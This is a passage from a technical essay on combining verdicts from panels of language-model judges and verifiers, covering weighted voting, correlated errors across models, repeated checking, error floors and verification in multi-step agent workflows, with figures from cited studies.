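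If a judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong work, both of its verdicts have the same weight. That weight is 2.20 for the 90% judge in the example above and 0.41 for each 60% judge. If correct and wrong work are equally common, the two weak judges cannot outvote the strong one, and accuracy returns to 90%. Six weak judges would have to vote together to overrule the strong one.

The lenient verifier's two verdicts have very different weights. Its acceptance adds log(0.96/0.75), or 0.25, and its rejection subtracts 1.83, so one rejection cancels about seven acceptances. A majority vote, however, counts both verdicts equally.

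### Panels that accept too much

Language models often behave like the lenient verifier. In *Beyond Consensus*, by Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), 14 models wrote comments to help high-school students fix 366 faulty Python programs, and all 14 then judged whether each comment was valid. People labeled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid. Most models accepted at least 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted the fewest valid ones, 83.8%.

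Since 92.5% of comments are valid, the prior log-odds that a comment is valid are 2.51. If each of the 14 models independently accepted 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones, three rejections would outweigh this prior and the other 11 acceptances combined. Jain and colleagues found by trial that a slightly higher threshold worked best, rejecting a comment if at least four models reject it. This minority veto caught 30.9% of invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of valid ones.

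Catching 31% of the invalid comments is still poor. If the veto decided which comments students saw, the share of valid comments would rise only from 92.5% to about 94%. Part of the problem is that the models missed many of the same comments. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 models, whereas only 2% would get past 14 independent verifiers that each caught 25%.

*Beyond Consensus* estimates what share of each generator's comments were valid, and its headline errors refer to that estimate. The veto's estimate was at most 2.8 percentage points off for any of the six labeled generators, partly because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. In 100 typical comments, the veto wrongly rejects about four and wrongly accepts about five. If only 60% of the comments were valid, the same error rates would produce an estimate of 85%. The six generators were also very similar,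 with true shares from 86.5% to 95.4%, so guessing 91% for all of them would have been at most 4.5 points off.

The second method in the paper corrects for the models' leniency directly. It uses the same equation as the Rogan–Gladen correction, but for many generators and verifiers at once. Fourteen generators and 14 verifiers give 196 acceptance rates, which the method uses to estimate 42 unknowns: the share of valid comments for each generator, and t and f for each verifier. A penalty keeps the estimates close to the known values for generators whose comments people have labeled. It is heaviest for the verifiers' ability to reject invalid comments.

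With no labeled generators, the estimates were up to 15.8 points off. With one, the error matched that of the best voting rule, and with five it fell to 1.2 points. Labeling five leaves only one generator to predict, so 1.2 is an average over six single predictions, while the veto's 2.8 is its worst error over all six generators. The regression also assumes that t and f are the same for every generator. Fiedler's results, described earlier, show that this assumption can fail badly.

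### Estimating error rates from the votes alone

Weighted voting needs error rates, and the safest way to get them is to test each verifier against ground truth. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates them from the votes alone:

1. Guess the correct verdict for each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as the truth, and work out the base rate and each verifier's t and f.
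3. Put these rates into the weighted-voting formula to get a probability that each item is correct.
4. Work out the rates again, counting an item with a probability of 80% as 0.8 of a correct item and 0.2 of a wrong one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

The accuracies of independent judges can be estimated from how often they agree, because such judges agree more often than chance only when their verdicts are correlated with the truth. Suppose three judges have accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, and half the items are correct. The strong judge agrees with each weak judge on 58% of items, and the weak judges agree with each other on 52%. If the judges are independent and better than chance, only those accuracies produce these three agreement rates.

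Now suppose the two weak judges are copies of one model and always give the same verdict. Each still agrees with the strong judge on 58% of items, but they agree with each other on 100%. If the judges were independent, this pattern would fit two perfect judges and one that is right 58% of the time. The method therefore gives the copies all the weight and the strong judge none, and accuracy falls to 60%. A builder can't detect this mistake from the votes alone and needs at least a few labeled items.

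Dawid–Skene can still help when the overlap is less extreme. *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2024) used panels of eight to ten small open models to detect invented facts in dialogue, check answers to trick questions and predict which chatbot answer people would prefer. Dawid–Skene beat majority voting on all three tasks, but on two of them the researchers had first used some labeled examples to remove judges that were no better than guessing.

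### Modeling the dependence between judges

Balasubramanian and colleagues include the overlap between judges in the statistical model, using an Ising model. It assigns each pair of judges a number, called a coupling, that is positive if the two tend to accept the same work. If the couplings are the same for correct and wrong work, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that account for the overlap. If the couplings differ, agreement between two particular judges is additional evidence about whether the work is correct.

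Their three-judge example shows how much the assumption of independence can matter. Judges 1 and 3 are very similar, and judge 2 is different. Judge 1 rejects an item, while judges 2 and 3 accept it. A calculation that assumes independence gives the item a 97% chance of being correct. But judges 1 and 3 rarely disagree, and when this pattern does occur, the true chance is 4%. The example is extreme, since the pattern turns up in only about one item in 400 and judges 1 and 3 are wrong more often than right.

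The method also did better on real data, where six judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate. None of the methods in the table used labels to combine the verdicts.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Same couplings for correct and wrong items | Different couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
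| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These gains are large for a change in how the votes are combined. The table leaves out the best single judge, so it doesn't show whether the panel outperformed that judge. The method also needs plenty of data, because even six judges form 15 pairs to account for. The results above come from models fitted on 1,000 to 3,000 unlabeled items.

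### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much information a panel loses through correlated errors. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The ground truth was the most common answer among 100 people. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets, then added 1,000 from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers.

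For each pair of judges, Kohli marked every item as right or wrong for each judge and calculated the correlation between the two sets of marks. If c is the average correlation over all pairs and k is the number of judges, then

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

If the correlation between judges is c, k judges are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)c) independent votes. This equals k with no correlation and 1 with perfect correlation. On the MNLI dataset, c was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Five judges were already equivalent to 1.96. Adding more judges can't raise the number above 1/c, about 2.6 here.

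To measure how much accuracy is lost when judges' errors are dependent, Kohli simulated judges that made the same kinds of mistake at the same rates as the real ones but voted independently. The simulation used separate error rates for items on which people mostly agreed, partly agreed or mostly disagreed, so that errors judges shared because an item was hard would not count as dependence.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
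|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Shortfall, in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

On the three sentence datasets, the panel fell 8 to 22 points short of independent voting. It beat the best single judge only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, well within the noise. Dropping a judge improved MNLI accuracy in six of nine cases.

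More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%, while Dawid–Skene lowered it to 70.7%. On AlphaNLI, Dawid–Skene raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, which closed about 11% of the shortfall and was the best result from a stable method. Weights based on the measured correlations closed 21% of the shortfall on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI. The Ising results are more encouraging, but nobody seems to have tried that method on Kohli's panel.

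Choosing models from different companies did not make their errors independent. On MNLI, the average error correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation, so the panel was equivalent to only 1.94 independent votes.

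Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. All nine judges missed the most common human answer on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of those came from the third of the sample with the most human disagreement. But the panel was worth even fewer votes on RewardBench, which has fixed answers, and only 2.67 votes on MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

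Unanimous verdicts are less reliable than they seem. When all nine judges gave the same answer on MNLI, that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

### From correlation to accuracy

The effective number of votes measures how much averaging reduces noise, so it doesn't directly give a panel's accuracy. Yang and colleagues predicted accuracy for juries made of repeated runs of one judge, using a statistical model in which each item has its own probability of a correct vote. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, whose spread between 0 and 1 depends on the error correlation. If the correlation is high, the votes on most items are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and extra votes don't help on those items. The model's predictions were within two percentage points of the juries' actual accuracy.

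It also fits Kohli's panel well, even though those judges were different models. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI. If each vote is counted only as right or wrong, nine independent judges of that quality would reach 87%. With a correlation of 0.39, the model predicts 71%, close to the actual 72%. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only about 72%.

A builder can do the same calculation with a few hundred labeled items, since Kohli found that the estimate of the effective number of votes stabilized after 200 to 300. If the correlation is high, adding a new source of evidence, such as a test or a document, will probably help more than adding another model that reads the same text.

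### Where panels still help

The MNLI panel scored 72.0%, 4.5 points above its average member, which helps a builder who doesn't know which judge is best. PoLL, an influential 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, found that panels of smaller, varied models did better than a single large judge on six datasets. Kohli sees no contradiction with this finding, because a panel can beat its average member without beating its best one.

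Later evidence is mostly consistent with this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested juries that take the median of their members' scores, and no jury reliably beat the most accurate judge on any of the seven panels.

A majority vote can beat every individual verifier even when their errors are correlated. The best example is *SynthAVE*, a study from Amazon (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), in which seven models, each with three different prompts, checked whether product descriptions supported statements such as "color: silver". The 21 configurations had an average error correlation of 0.36, which made them equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Their majority vote was still 95.0% accurate, better than any single configuration. Mixing models helped more than mixing prompts. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8%, and one model with three prompts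 reached 89.9%.

However, Scarinci and colleagues established the ground truth in a way that favors the panel. A program had generated each item with a label, and the researchers accepted that label without further review if the panel's majority agreed with it. This happened for 89% of the items, and any judge that disagreed with the majority on one of them counted as wrong. An expert audited 400 of these items and overturned 3%. Allowing for such errors would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous verdicts in the audit, which suggests that unanimity is stronger evidence of a correct verdict when a question has a clear answer in the text.

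Panels can also reduce bias toward particular models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers. They compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, because a family with better answers should win more often even when judges are unbiased. Judges favored their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing which families were on the panel altered 18.5% of the results relative to a balanced panel. A mixed panel won't remove a bias that all its members share, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. In this study, swapping the order of the answers reversed 55.4% of the verdicts.

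Agreement within a panel doesn't show that the verdicts are right. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), three models vote on whether an answer about an office document contains each expected fact. Any two of them reach the same verdict as the full panel on 78% to 89% of the facts. The third judge therefore affects the result fairly often, but only a comparison with human labels could show whether it improves the verdicts.

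### Keeping or dropping weak judges

With a labeled sample, a builder can drop the weakest judges or, better in theory, keep them with low weights. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Yanran Li, 2026) extends the jury theorem to judges of any quality. It shows that, among independent judges, one that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the formula gives the first judge a negative weight, which reverses its verdicts. A judge adds nothing only if it is right exactly half the time.

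Dropping weak judges gave more accurate verdicts on two benchmarks. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers, a majority vote of 38 judges was right 70.4% of the time, and a weighted vote of the same judges was right 73.9% of the time. A weighted vote of just the three most accurate judges was right 80.3% of the time. On RewardBench, with 104 judges, the same three methods reached 90.2%, 93.6% and 95.7%.

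Weighted voting also made the panel far too confident. Li measured this with log loss, which heavily penalizes a forecast for giving the right answer a low probability. On JudgeBench, log loss was 1.23 for the weighted vote and 0.57 for the plain share of votes, even though the weighted vote was more accurate. The overconfidence probably arises because the judges are correlated, but the formula treats their 38 overlapping opinions as independent evidence.

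Li's main result is that the full panel does better than the best five judges after calibration, which adjusts probabilities to match labeled examples. On JudgeBench, log loss after calibration was 0.016 for the full panel and 0.019 for the best five judges, and most of the other comparisons also favored the full panel.

Those figures are hard to reconcile with the accuracy results. A log loss of 0.016 is possible only if the probabilities favored the wrong answer on at most 2.3% of pairs, yet the same votes were wrong on 26% before calibration. Rescaling a score wouldn't normally correct that many mistakes. It could if the data coded the correct answer the same way for nearly every pair, because the calibration step could then learn the answer without using the votes. Until someone rules this out, the result is weak evidence for keeping poor judges. A builder who repeats the test can avoid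 this problem by coding the correct answer one way for about half the pairs and the other way for the rest.

### When a member or the vote itself fails

The calculations so far assume that every member returns a verdict. Suppose each of three members independently fails on 10% of items, because of a timeout or unreadable output, and the system counts a failure as a rejection. All three return a verdict on only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of items. If approval must be unanimous, the system therefore rejects 27% of correct work because of these failures, before counting any mistaken rejections. With five members, the loss is 41%. If only two of three members must approve, it is less than 3%. A later section describes a proof-search system whose panel could not approve anything.

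In Jain and colleagues' data, 9.7% of verdicts were missing. Their majority rule required eight of the 14 models to call a comment valid, so a missing verdict had the same effect as a rejection. The rule's worst error in estimating a generator's share of valid comments was 14.8 percentage points. Recovering some of the missing verdicts, for example by accepting "incorrect" as a synonym for "invalid", reduced the missing share to 3.5% and the worst error to 4.8 points. Missing verdicts hardly affected the minority veto, because it counts only explicit rejections. But a veto rule needs a minimum number of verdicts, or it will accept every comment when every model fails to return a verdict.

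If failures are independent, rerunning each check that returns no verdict once cuts each verifier's failure rate from 10% to 1%. A panel of three that requires unanimity then loses only about 3% of correct work to missing verdicts.

The program that counts the votes can fail too. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, include this in a model of a whole system's reliability, published in November. For a majority of three,

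chance of system failure = v + (1 − v)F

where v is the chance that the voting step fails and F is the chance that at least two members fail. However good the members are, the system can't fail less often than v. The model also lets some of the best member's failures have a cause that affects all three members at once. If all of them do, voting can't beat the best member.

The researchers applied this to a system that reads official web pages and lists the hazard codes for chemicals. Three models each read the pages for nine substances ten times, and the system kept any code that at least two models reported. On the seven substances with several codes, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69, and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed in 1 of 70. Voting limited the effect of Qwen's errors but was no better than using GPT-5-mini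 alone. In the researchers' reliability model, a voting step that fails 5% of the time would make the whole system about as unreliable as Gemini alone.

These rates are very rough because they come from only nine substances. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, both should have been wrong in about three runs. They were never wrong together, but each model's failures came from just a few substances.

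In the one vote that failed, a call to Gemini returned an error, and the system then required the other two models to agree on every code. It lost a code that GPT-5-mini had found because Qwen had left it out. The missing verdict had in effect turned a majority vote into a unanimous one. A builder can find this kind of fault before release by deleting one member's verdict at a time from recorded votes and checking what the system decides.

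## Checking the same work repeatedly and checking long chains of steps

Whether repeated checks let fewer mistakes through depends on how the system combines the results. It can require the work to pass every check, or it can keep checking until the work passes once. The table compares these rules for independent checks, using the verifier from earlier sections (t = 0.9, f = 0.2) and a generator that is right 40% of the time.

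| Rule | Correct work accepted | Wrong work accepted | Accepted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90% | 20% | 75% |
| Three passes required | 72.9% | 0.8% | 98% |
| One pass in up to three tries | 99.9% | 48.8% | 58% |

A system can easily end up rechecking the same work until it passes, even unintentionally. For example, a script might rerun an unreliable test until it succeeds, or an agent might resubmit unchanged work after a rejection. If the system instead generates a new attempt after each rejection, each attempt gets only one check, so the accuracy of accepted work stays at 75% if all tasks are equally hard.

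The odds rule from earlier sections also covers repeated passes. According to *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper, each further independent pass multiplies the odds that the work is correct by t/f, so they reach 13.5:1 after two passes and about 61:1 after three. If work is accepted when it passes at least one of three tries, acceptance multiplies the odds by only 0.999/0.488, or about 2. With more tries this factor falls toward 1, so the accuracy of accepted work falls toward the base rate.

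### The bound in PRIME

Xu, Yu and colleagues (February 2026) confuse the two rules in a proof in *PRIME*. The paper describes a system that carries out long procedures, such as sorting a list or simulating a simple computer. One agent performs the steps, another checks them, and a third decides when to go back. According to the proof, if the verifier misses a violation with probability β, the chance of accepting a wrong solution after K attempts is at most β^K. For β = 0.05 and K = 5, that bound is about 3 in 10 million.

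The bound would hold if one solution had to pass five independent checks. In the full algorithm, however, each round generates new candidate solutions and checks the most common one. The system returns the first solution that passes, so a wrong answer needs to pass only once. If the candidate in every round were wrong and the final checks were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This is roughly 700,000 times the stated bound.

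A shorter version of the algorithm in the same paper collects all the candidates first and checks only the winner of the vote. A wrong winner has up to a 5% chance of passing. If nothing passes, both versions return the candidate with the lowest violation score, so users can receive an answer that the verifier rejected. Xu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 93.8% on 86 kinds of task, but this figure doesn't test the bound because it doesn't separate accepted answers from rejected ones that the system returned anyway.

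It would be easy to change the design to require five independent passes on a fixed answer. The paper gives the verifier a false reject rate of 1%, so the changed design would still accept 95% of correct answers. Even then, the bound would hold only if the verifier's misses were independent.

### Errors that the verifier always misses

Suppose the verifier always accepts the same 10% of wrong work, perhaps because it lacks some knowledge. It accepts any other wrong work 11% of the time, independently on each check, so its false accept rate on a single check is still 20%. The table compares this verifier with one whose checks are fully independent. Both accept correct work 90% of the time on each check, and the generator is right 40% of the time.

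| Passes required | Correct work accepted | Wrong work accepted, independent | Accepted accuracy, independent | Wrong work accepted, 10% always missed | Accepted accuracy, 10% always missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 75.0% | 20.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 81% | 4% | 93.1% | 11.1% | 82.9% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.8% | 98.4% | 10.1% | 82.8% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.03% | 99.9% | 10.0% | 79.7% |
| 10 | 35% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | 10.0% | 69.9% |

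Repeating the check never brings false accepts below the 10% floor. Accepted accuracy falls after the second pass, because further checks keep rejecting correct work while the remaining wrong work passes every time. A verifier that never rejected correct work would avoid this decline, but its accepted accuracy still couldn't exceed 87%, because out of 100 pieces it would accept all 40 correct ones and at least 6 wrong ones.

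False rejects can be just as persistent. In the OSVerify experiments, ordinary repeated judging rejected some correct proofs every time. If the verifier in this example always rejected the same 10% of correct work, extra passes would reject no more correct work, and the accuracy of accepted work would level off at about 86%.

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) derives the same kind of floor on the error rate for critics that share a blind spot. If 60% of claims are wrong and the critics can't see 10% of those errors, 6% of all claims will be undetected errors, however many of these critics check them. Lowering the floor requires something new, such as another source of evidence, a tool, a human expert or a formal proof.

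*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes using agents to attack results in economic theory, including numerical simulations that used a single random seed. Rerunning such a simulation with the same seed would repeat the same test, but just changing the seed could expose an error. The paper treats surviving these attacks as evidence for a claim, not proof, because the agents that proposed and attacked it may both rely on the same false lemma.

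### Estimating the floor

A builder can estimate the floor by running the verifier several times on work known to be wrong. If it checks 200 wrong pieces ten times each and accepts 20 of them every time, the estimated floor is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 15%. Running more checks on the same 200 pieces won't narrow this interval much, because its width depends mainly on the number of pieces.

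This count tends to overestimate the floor, because a piece that the verifier accepts 75% of the time still has about a 6% chance of passing all ten checks. The overestimate hardly matters for choosing the number of checks, since such a piece would often pass three or five.

With fewer runs, a simple model helps. Let f₁ be the share of wrong work accepted on one check and f₂ the share accepted on two checks in a row. If the verifier always accepts some wrong pieces and accepts all the others at one common rate, then

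floor = 1 − (1 − f₁)² / (1 − 2f₁ + f₂)

With f₁ = 20% and f₂ = 11.1%, the floor is 10%. This estimate is rough because real errors vary more in how hard they are to spot than it assumes. The runs also need to use the finished system's settings. A model with randomness turned off will usually repeat its verdict, which makes the floor nearly equal to the false accept rate. In the tests of judge stability described earlier, even runs with some randomness mostly repeated the same mistakes.

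### Proofs that must pass five times

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes the best-known system that requires a proof to pass verification repeatedly. A model writes a proof and tries to improve it, a verifier lists errors and gaps, and the model revises the proof. This cycle repeats, and the system accepts a proof only after it passes five checks. With each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5), the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Without the pipeline, choosing the best of 32 attempts had scored between 21% and 38%, depending on the model.

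Huang and Yang report from experience, without having measured error rates, that the verifier seldom misses a critical error and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed. The second claim assumes that there are few critical errors the verifier would miss every time.

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, ran the same code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 30 harder problems, and experts graded the results. The pipeline returned proofs for 28 problems but earned 24.8% of the available points, about 52 of 210. A perfect proof earns seven points, so at most seven of the 28 proofs were perfect, and at least 21 had a fault despite passing five checks.

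A high floor could explain this, but so could the number of tries. The rerun allowed up to 100 runs per problem, each with up to 30 checks, and a run stopped early after ten failures in a row. Suppose the model can't solve a problem at all, and each check independently has a 20% chance of accepting a wrong proof. The chance that at least one wrong proof gets the required five passes in a row is then about 40%. At a 30% chance per check, this is almost certain. Checking the 28 returned proofs again would help distinguish the two explanations, since wrong proofs that got through by luck would mostly fail, while those that make up the floor would keep passing.

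The pipeline did much better on problems where the model alone was stronger. On a 2025 competition for university students, the pipeline scored 94.5% in an outside evaluation, compared with 57.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. On Luong and colleagues' harder set, the model alone scored 17.6%, so most of the proofs reaching the verifier were probably wrong.

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how many errors repeated checking catches. They counted a step as wrong if any of up to eight runs flagged it. On competition proofs from Hard2Verify, this found around 90% of the wrong steps, both for an ordinary judge and for a method that checks proofs in parts. The results don't establish whether more than eight runs would find the rest, and the number of false alarms rose with the number of runs.

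Splitting a proof into parts can help more than repeating the same check. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, stopping as soon as a check finds an error. On 1,000 graded olympiad proofs, this reduced GPT-5-mini's false accept rate from about 34% to 18%, but also lowered its true accept rate from 92% to 85%. If the generator is right 40% of the time, the share of accepted proofs that are correct rises from about 64% to 75%. This gain is useful but far smaller than seven independent checks would give. Taking a majority vote over repeated checks of the whole proof hardly helped.

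### Chains of dependent steps

If a task has ten steps that must all be right, and each is independently right 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Checking each step can prevent an early mistake from ruining the rest, but it can introduce a mistake if it leads to changing a correct step.

Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, models this with four rates:

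- the catch rate c, the share of wrong steps that the verifier flags
- the fix rate r, the share of flagged wrong steps that the agent repairs
- the false-alarm rate a, the share of correct steps that the verifier flags
- the breakage rate b, the share of these false alarms that lead the agent to spoil the step

The catch rate is one minus the false accept rate, and the false-alarm rate is the false reject rate. If p is the chance that a step is right before checking, its chance of being right afterwards is

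p(1 − ab) + (1 − p)cr

Checking therefore helps only if it repairs more steps than it spoils, that is, if (1 − p)cr > pab. If c = 0.8, r = 0.75, a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, checking repairs 3% of all steps but spoils 4.75%, so each step's reliability drops from 95% to 93.25%. The ten-step chain then succeeds only about 50% of the time, even though the verifier catches most errors.

The table keeps these values of c, r and b but varies the reliability of the steps and the false-alarm rate.

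| Reliability of each step | Ten steps, no checks | With 10% false alarms | With 1% false alarms | Highest false-alarm rate at which checking helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| 95% | 60% | 50% | 78% | 6.3% |
| 99% | 90% | 58% | 91% | 1.2% |

A verifier that helps a weak agent can badly harm a strong one, which has fewer errors to fix and more correct steps to spoil. Anyone who upgrades the agent should therefore test whether the old checks still help. Making the agent less likely to spoil a correct step after a false alarm works as well as reducing false alarms, since only the product ab matters. For example, the agent could change a step only after confirming the objection.

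### What one company measured

Dastidar is the founder and chief executive of Leni, which sells an AI business analyst, and the paper evaluates Leni's own product. In its main test, Claude Opus 4.6 edited spreadsheets for 400 tasks. Another program recalculated the formulas, and a small model trained by Leni compared the results with the request. The check ran on 397 of the 400 tasks.

| Verdict | Correct spreadsheet | Wrong spreadsheet |
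|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 357 | 32 |
| Flagged | 0 | 8, of which the agent repaired 6 |

The catch rate was 8 of 40, or 20%, and the fix rate was 6 of 8, or 75%. No correct spreadsheet was recorded as flagged, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 1%, and the breakage rate can't be estimated. The other rates are rough, since the data are compatible with a catch rate from about 10% to 35%.

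The false-alarm rate of zero may also be too low. In 26 tasks, the agent changed its spreadsheet after the first round of checking, but the table counts only eight tasks as flagged. If some of the other changes followed objections to correct work, the true rate is higher.

The whole system scored 91.25%, compared with 80.25% for the plain model on the public leaderboard. Better instructions and software around the model accounted for 9.5 points of the difference, and verification added the other 1.5 by repairing six tasks. Dastidar notes that the mathematical model predicts this gain from verification, but the prediction uses rates calculated from the same six repairs, so the agreement doesn't test the model. At the same fix rate, a verifier that caught all 40 errors would have repaired 30 tasks, a gain of 7.5 points.

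When Claude checked its own spreadsheets in place of the small trained verifier, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. This fits the evidence that models are lenient with their own work, but the results come from single runs, and the difference is small enough to be chance. The verifier was also trained for the job, so separating the effect of training from that of independence would require testing a model from another company that was not trained to check work.

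These rates describe whole tasks, so they can't be used directly for the steps of a chain. The model also predicts that checking helps more in longer chains, but this remains untested. An earlier analysis of GAIA seemed to support the prediction, but the effect disappeared after Dastidar corrected a score that had mixed results from single attempts with the best of several attempts.

### Where to put a limited number of checks

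In this model, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the steps' reliabilities, so the value of a check depends on how likely the step is to be wrong and how well the verifier can judge it, not on the step's position. Suppose nine steps are 99% reliable and one is 70% reliable. Without checks, the chain succeeds 64% of the time. With the rates from the earlier example, checking only the weak step raises this to 77%, while checking every step lowers it to 52%.

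The position of checks does affect how much work is wasted. Suppose a perfect verifier sends the agent back to the last point that passed, and each check takes as much work as one step. The table shows the average work needed to finish ten steps that are each 95% reliable.

| Check after | Steps performed | Checks performed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 10.5 | 10.5 | 21.1 |
| Every five steps | 12.9 | 2.6 | 15.5 |
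| The last step only | 16.7 | 1.7 | 18.4 |

Checking every step is best when checks take almost no time or compute. When they take a lot, it makes sense to check several steps together, preferably ending each group at a definite result the verifier can test. A step that can't be undone, such as a payment, still needs its own check beforehand.

Real steps aren't independent. An agent that misreads the task may get every later step wrong, which is a reason to check its reading of the task early. *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents SeqCV, a system designed for such cases. SeqCV checks short pieces of output before later work builds on them, and keeps a piece only if different models consistently support it. Otherwise, it discards the piece and divides the subtask further. SeqCV improved accuracy by up to 30% over other agent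 systems, but it also changes the order of the work and how tasks are divided, so the gain can't be credited to the checks alone.

For a finished proof or report, the equivalent choice is which parts to check separately. Barkallah and colleagues have a model rewrite a proof as short blocks, each with its assumptions, conclusion and argument. The verifier checks one block at a time and assumes that any results the block relies on are correct, because it checks those separately. In one olympiad solution, an early lemma said that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, and the verifier caught the mismatch when it checked that block.

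On 100 research papers with known errors, checking block by block found more of the errors than judging the whole text at once, and produced fewer complaints that didn't match a known error. However, the rewritten proof may differ from the original and hide or introduce an error. A model can compare the two versions and fix discrepancies, but this comparison can also be wrong.

### When to stop

The value of another pass depends on how much wrong work it removes and how much correct work it loses. The figures below show both per 100 pieces of work for the verifier that always misses 10% of wrong work.

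| Extra pass | Wrong pieces removed | Correct pieces lost | Worth adding if a false accept costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 5.3 | 3.6 | 0.7 times a false reject |
| Third | 0.6 | 3.2 | 5.5 times a false reject |
| Fourth | 0.07 | 2.9 | 44 times a false reject |

If a false accept does twice as much harm as a false reject, the system should stop at two passes. If it does ten times as much, a third pass is worthwhile, before counting the cost of running it. Money for more passes would probably be better spent on a different kind of evidence. The builder should set the number of passes beforehand and rerun a failed check only if it crashed or ran on the wrong version. If the agent disputes a rejection, the system can send the dispute to a different verifier or a person instead of asking the same verifier until it agrees.

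Revision loops also need a limit, because each round can spoil correct work. If the four rates stay the same, repeated rounds on one piece of work move its chance of being right toward cr/(cr + ab), which is 92% with the rates from the chain example. A starting chance of 60% rises to 81% after one round and 88% after two, but a starting chance of 95% falls toward 92%.

This matches the 2023 experiment in the first section, where repeated self-review made GPT-4 less accurate. More recently, Huang, Tang and colleagues got better results from revision loops with Gemini 3 Pro on the six problems of the 2025 IMO. The plain model scored 13 of 42 points, a loop with 12 repeated checks scored 17, and a loop that checked progressively smaller parts scored 22. The last loop also used about a quarter fewer tokens than the one with repeated checks. On another set of hard problems, loops turned some correct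 solutions into wrong ones, but overall accuracy still rose.

The quality of the objections probably explains much of the difference, because a weak verifier gives the generator many more bad reasons to change correct work. The same researchers reviewed cases where a verifier rejected a proof that the graders had marked correct. With Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. With GPT-5, only 2 of 20 were baseless, and in 9 cases the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed.

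Huang and Yang's pipeline protects against this in two ways. It can review the list of objections before acting on them, and the generator can dispute an objection and clarify the proof instead. The pipeline also restarts its count of passes after a revision. A builder can also save every version so that a late revision can't overwrite a better draft. If the loop reaches its limit without an accepted version, the system should report that it has no verified result, even if the last draft looks better than the first.

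## How wrong verdicts spread to other agents

In a multi-agent system, other agents act on a verifier's verdicts. They build on accepted work, read the criticism of rejected work and copy methods that were accepted. A wrong verdict can therefore do harm far beyond the work under review.

A wrong verdict spreads most simply when other agents use the wrongly accepted result as a premise. Suppose a verifier accepts a false lemma (a small result meant for use in larger proofs) and 100 later proofs rely on it. A verifier checking one of those proofs will normally take the lemma as given, so it can find every step sound and still accept a false conclusion.

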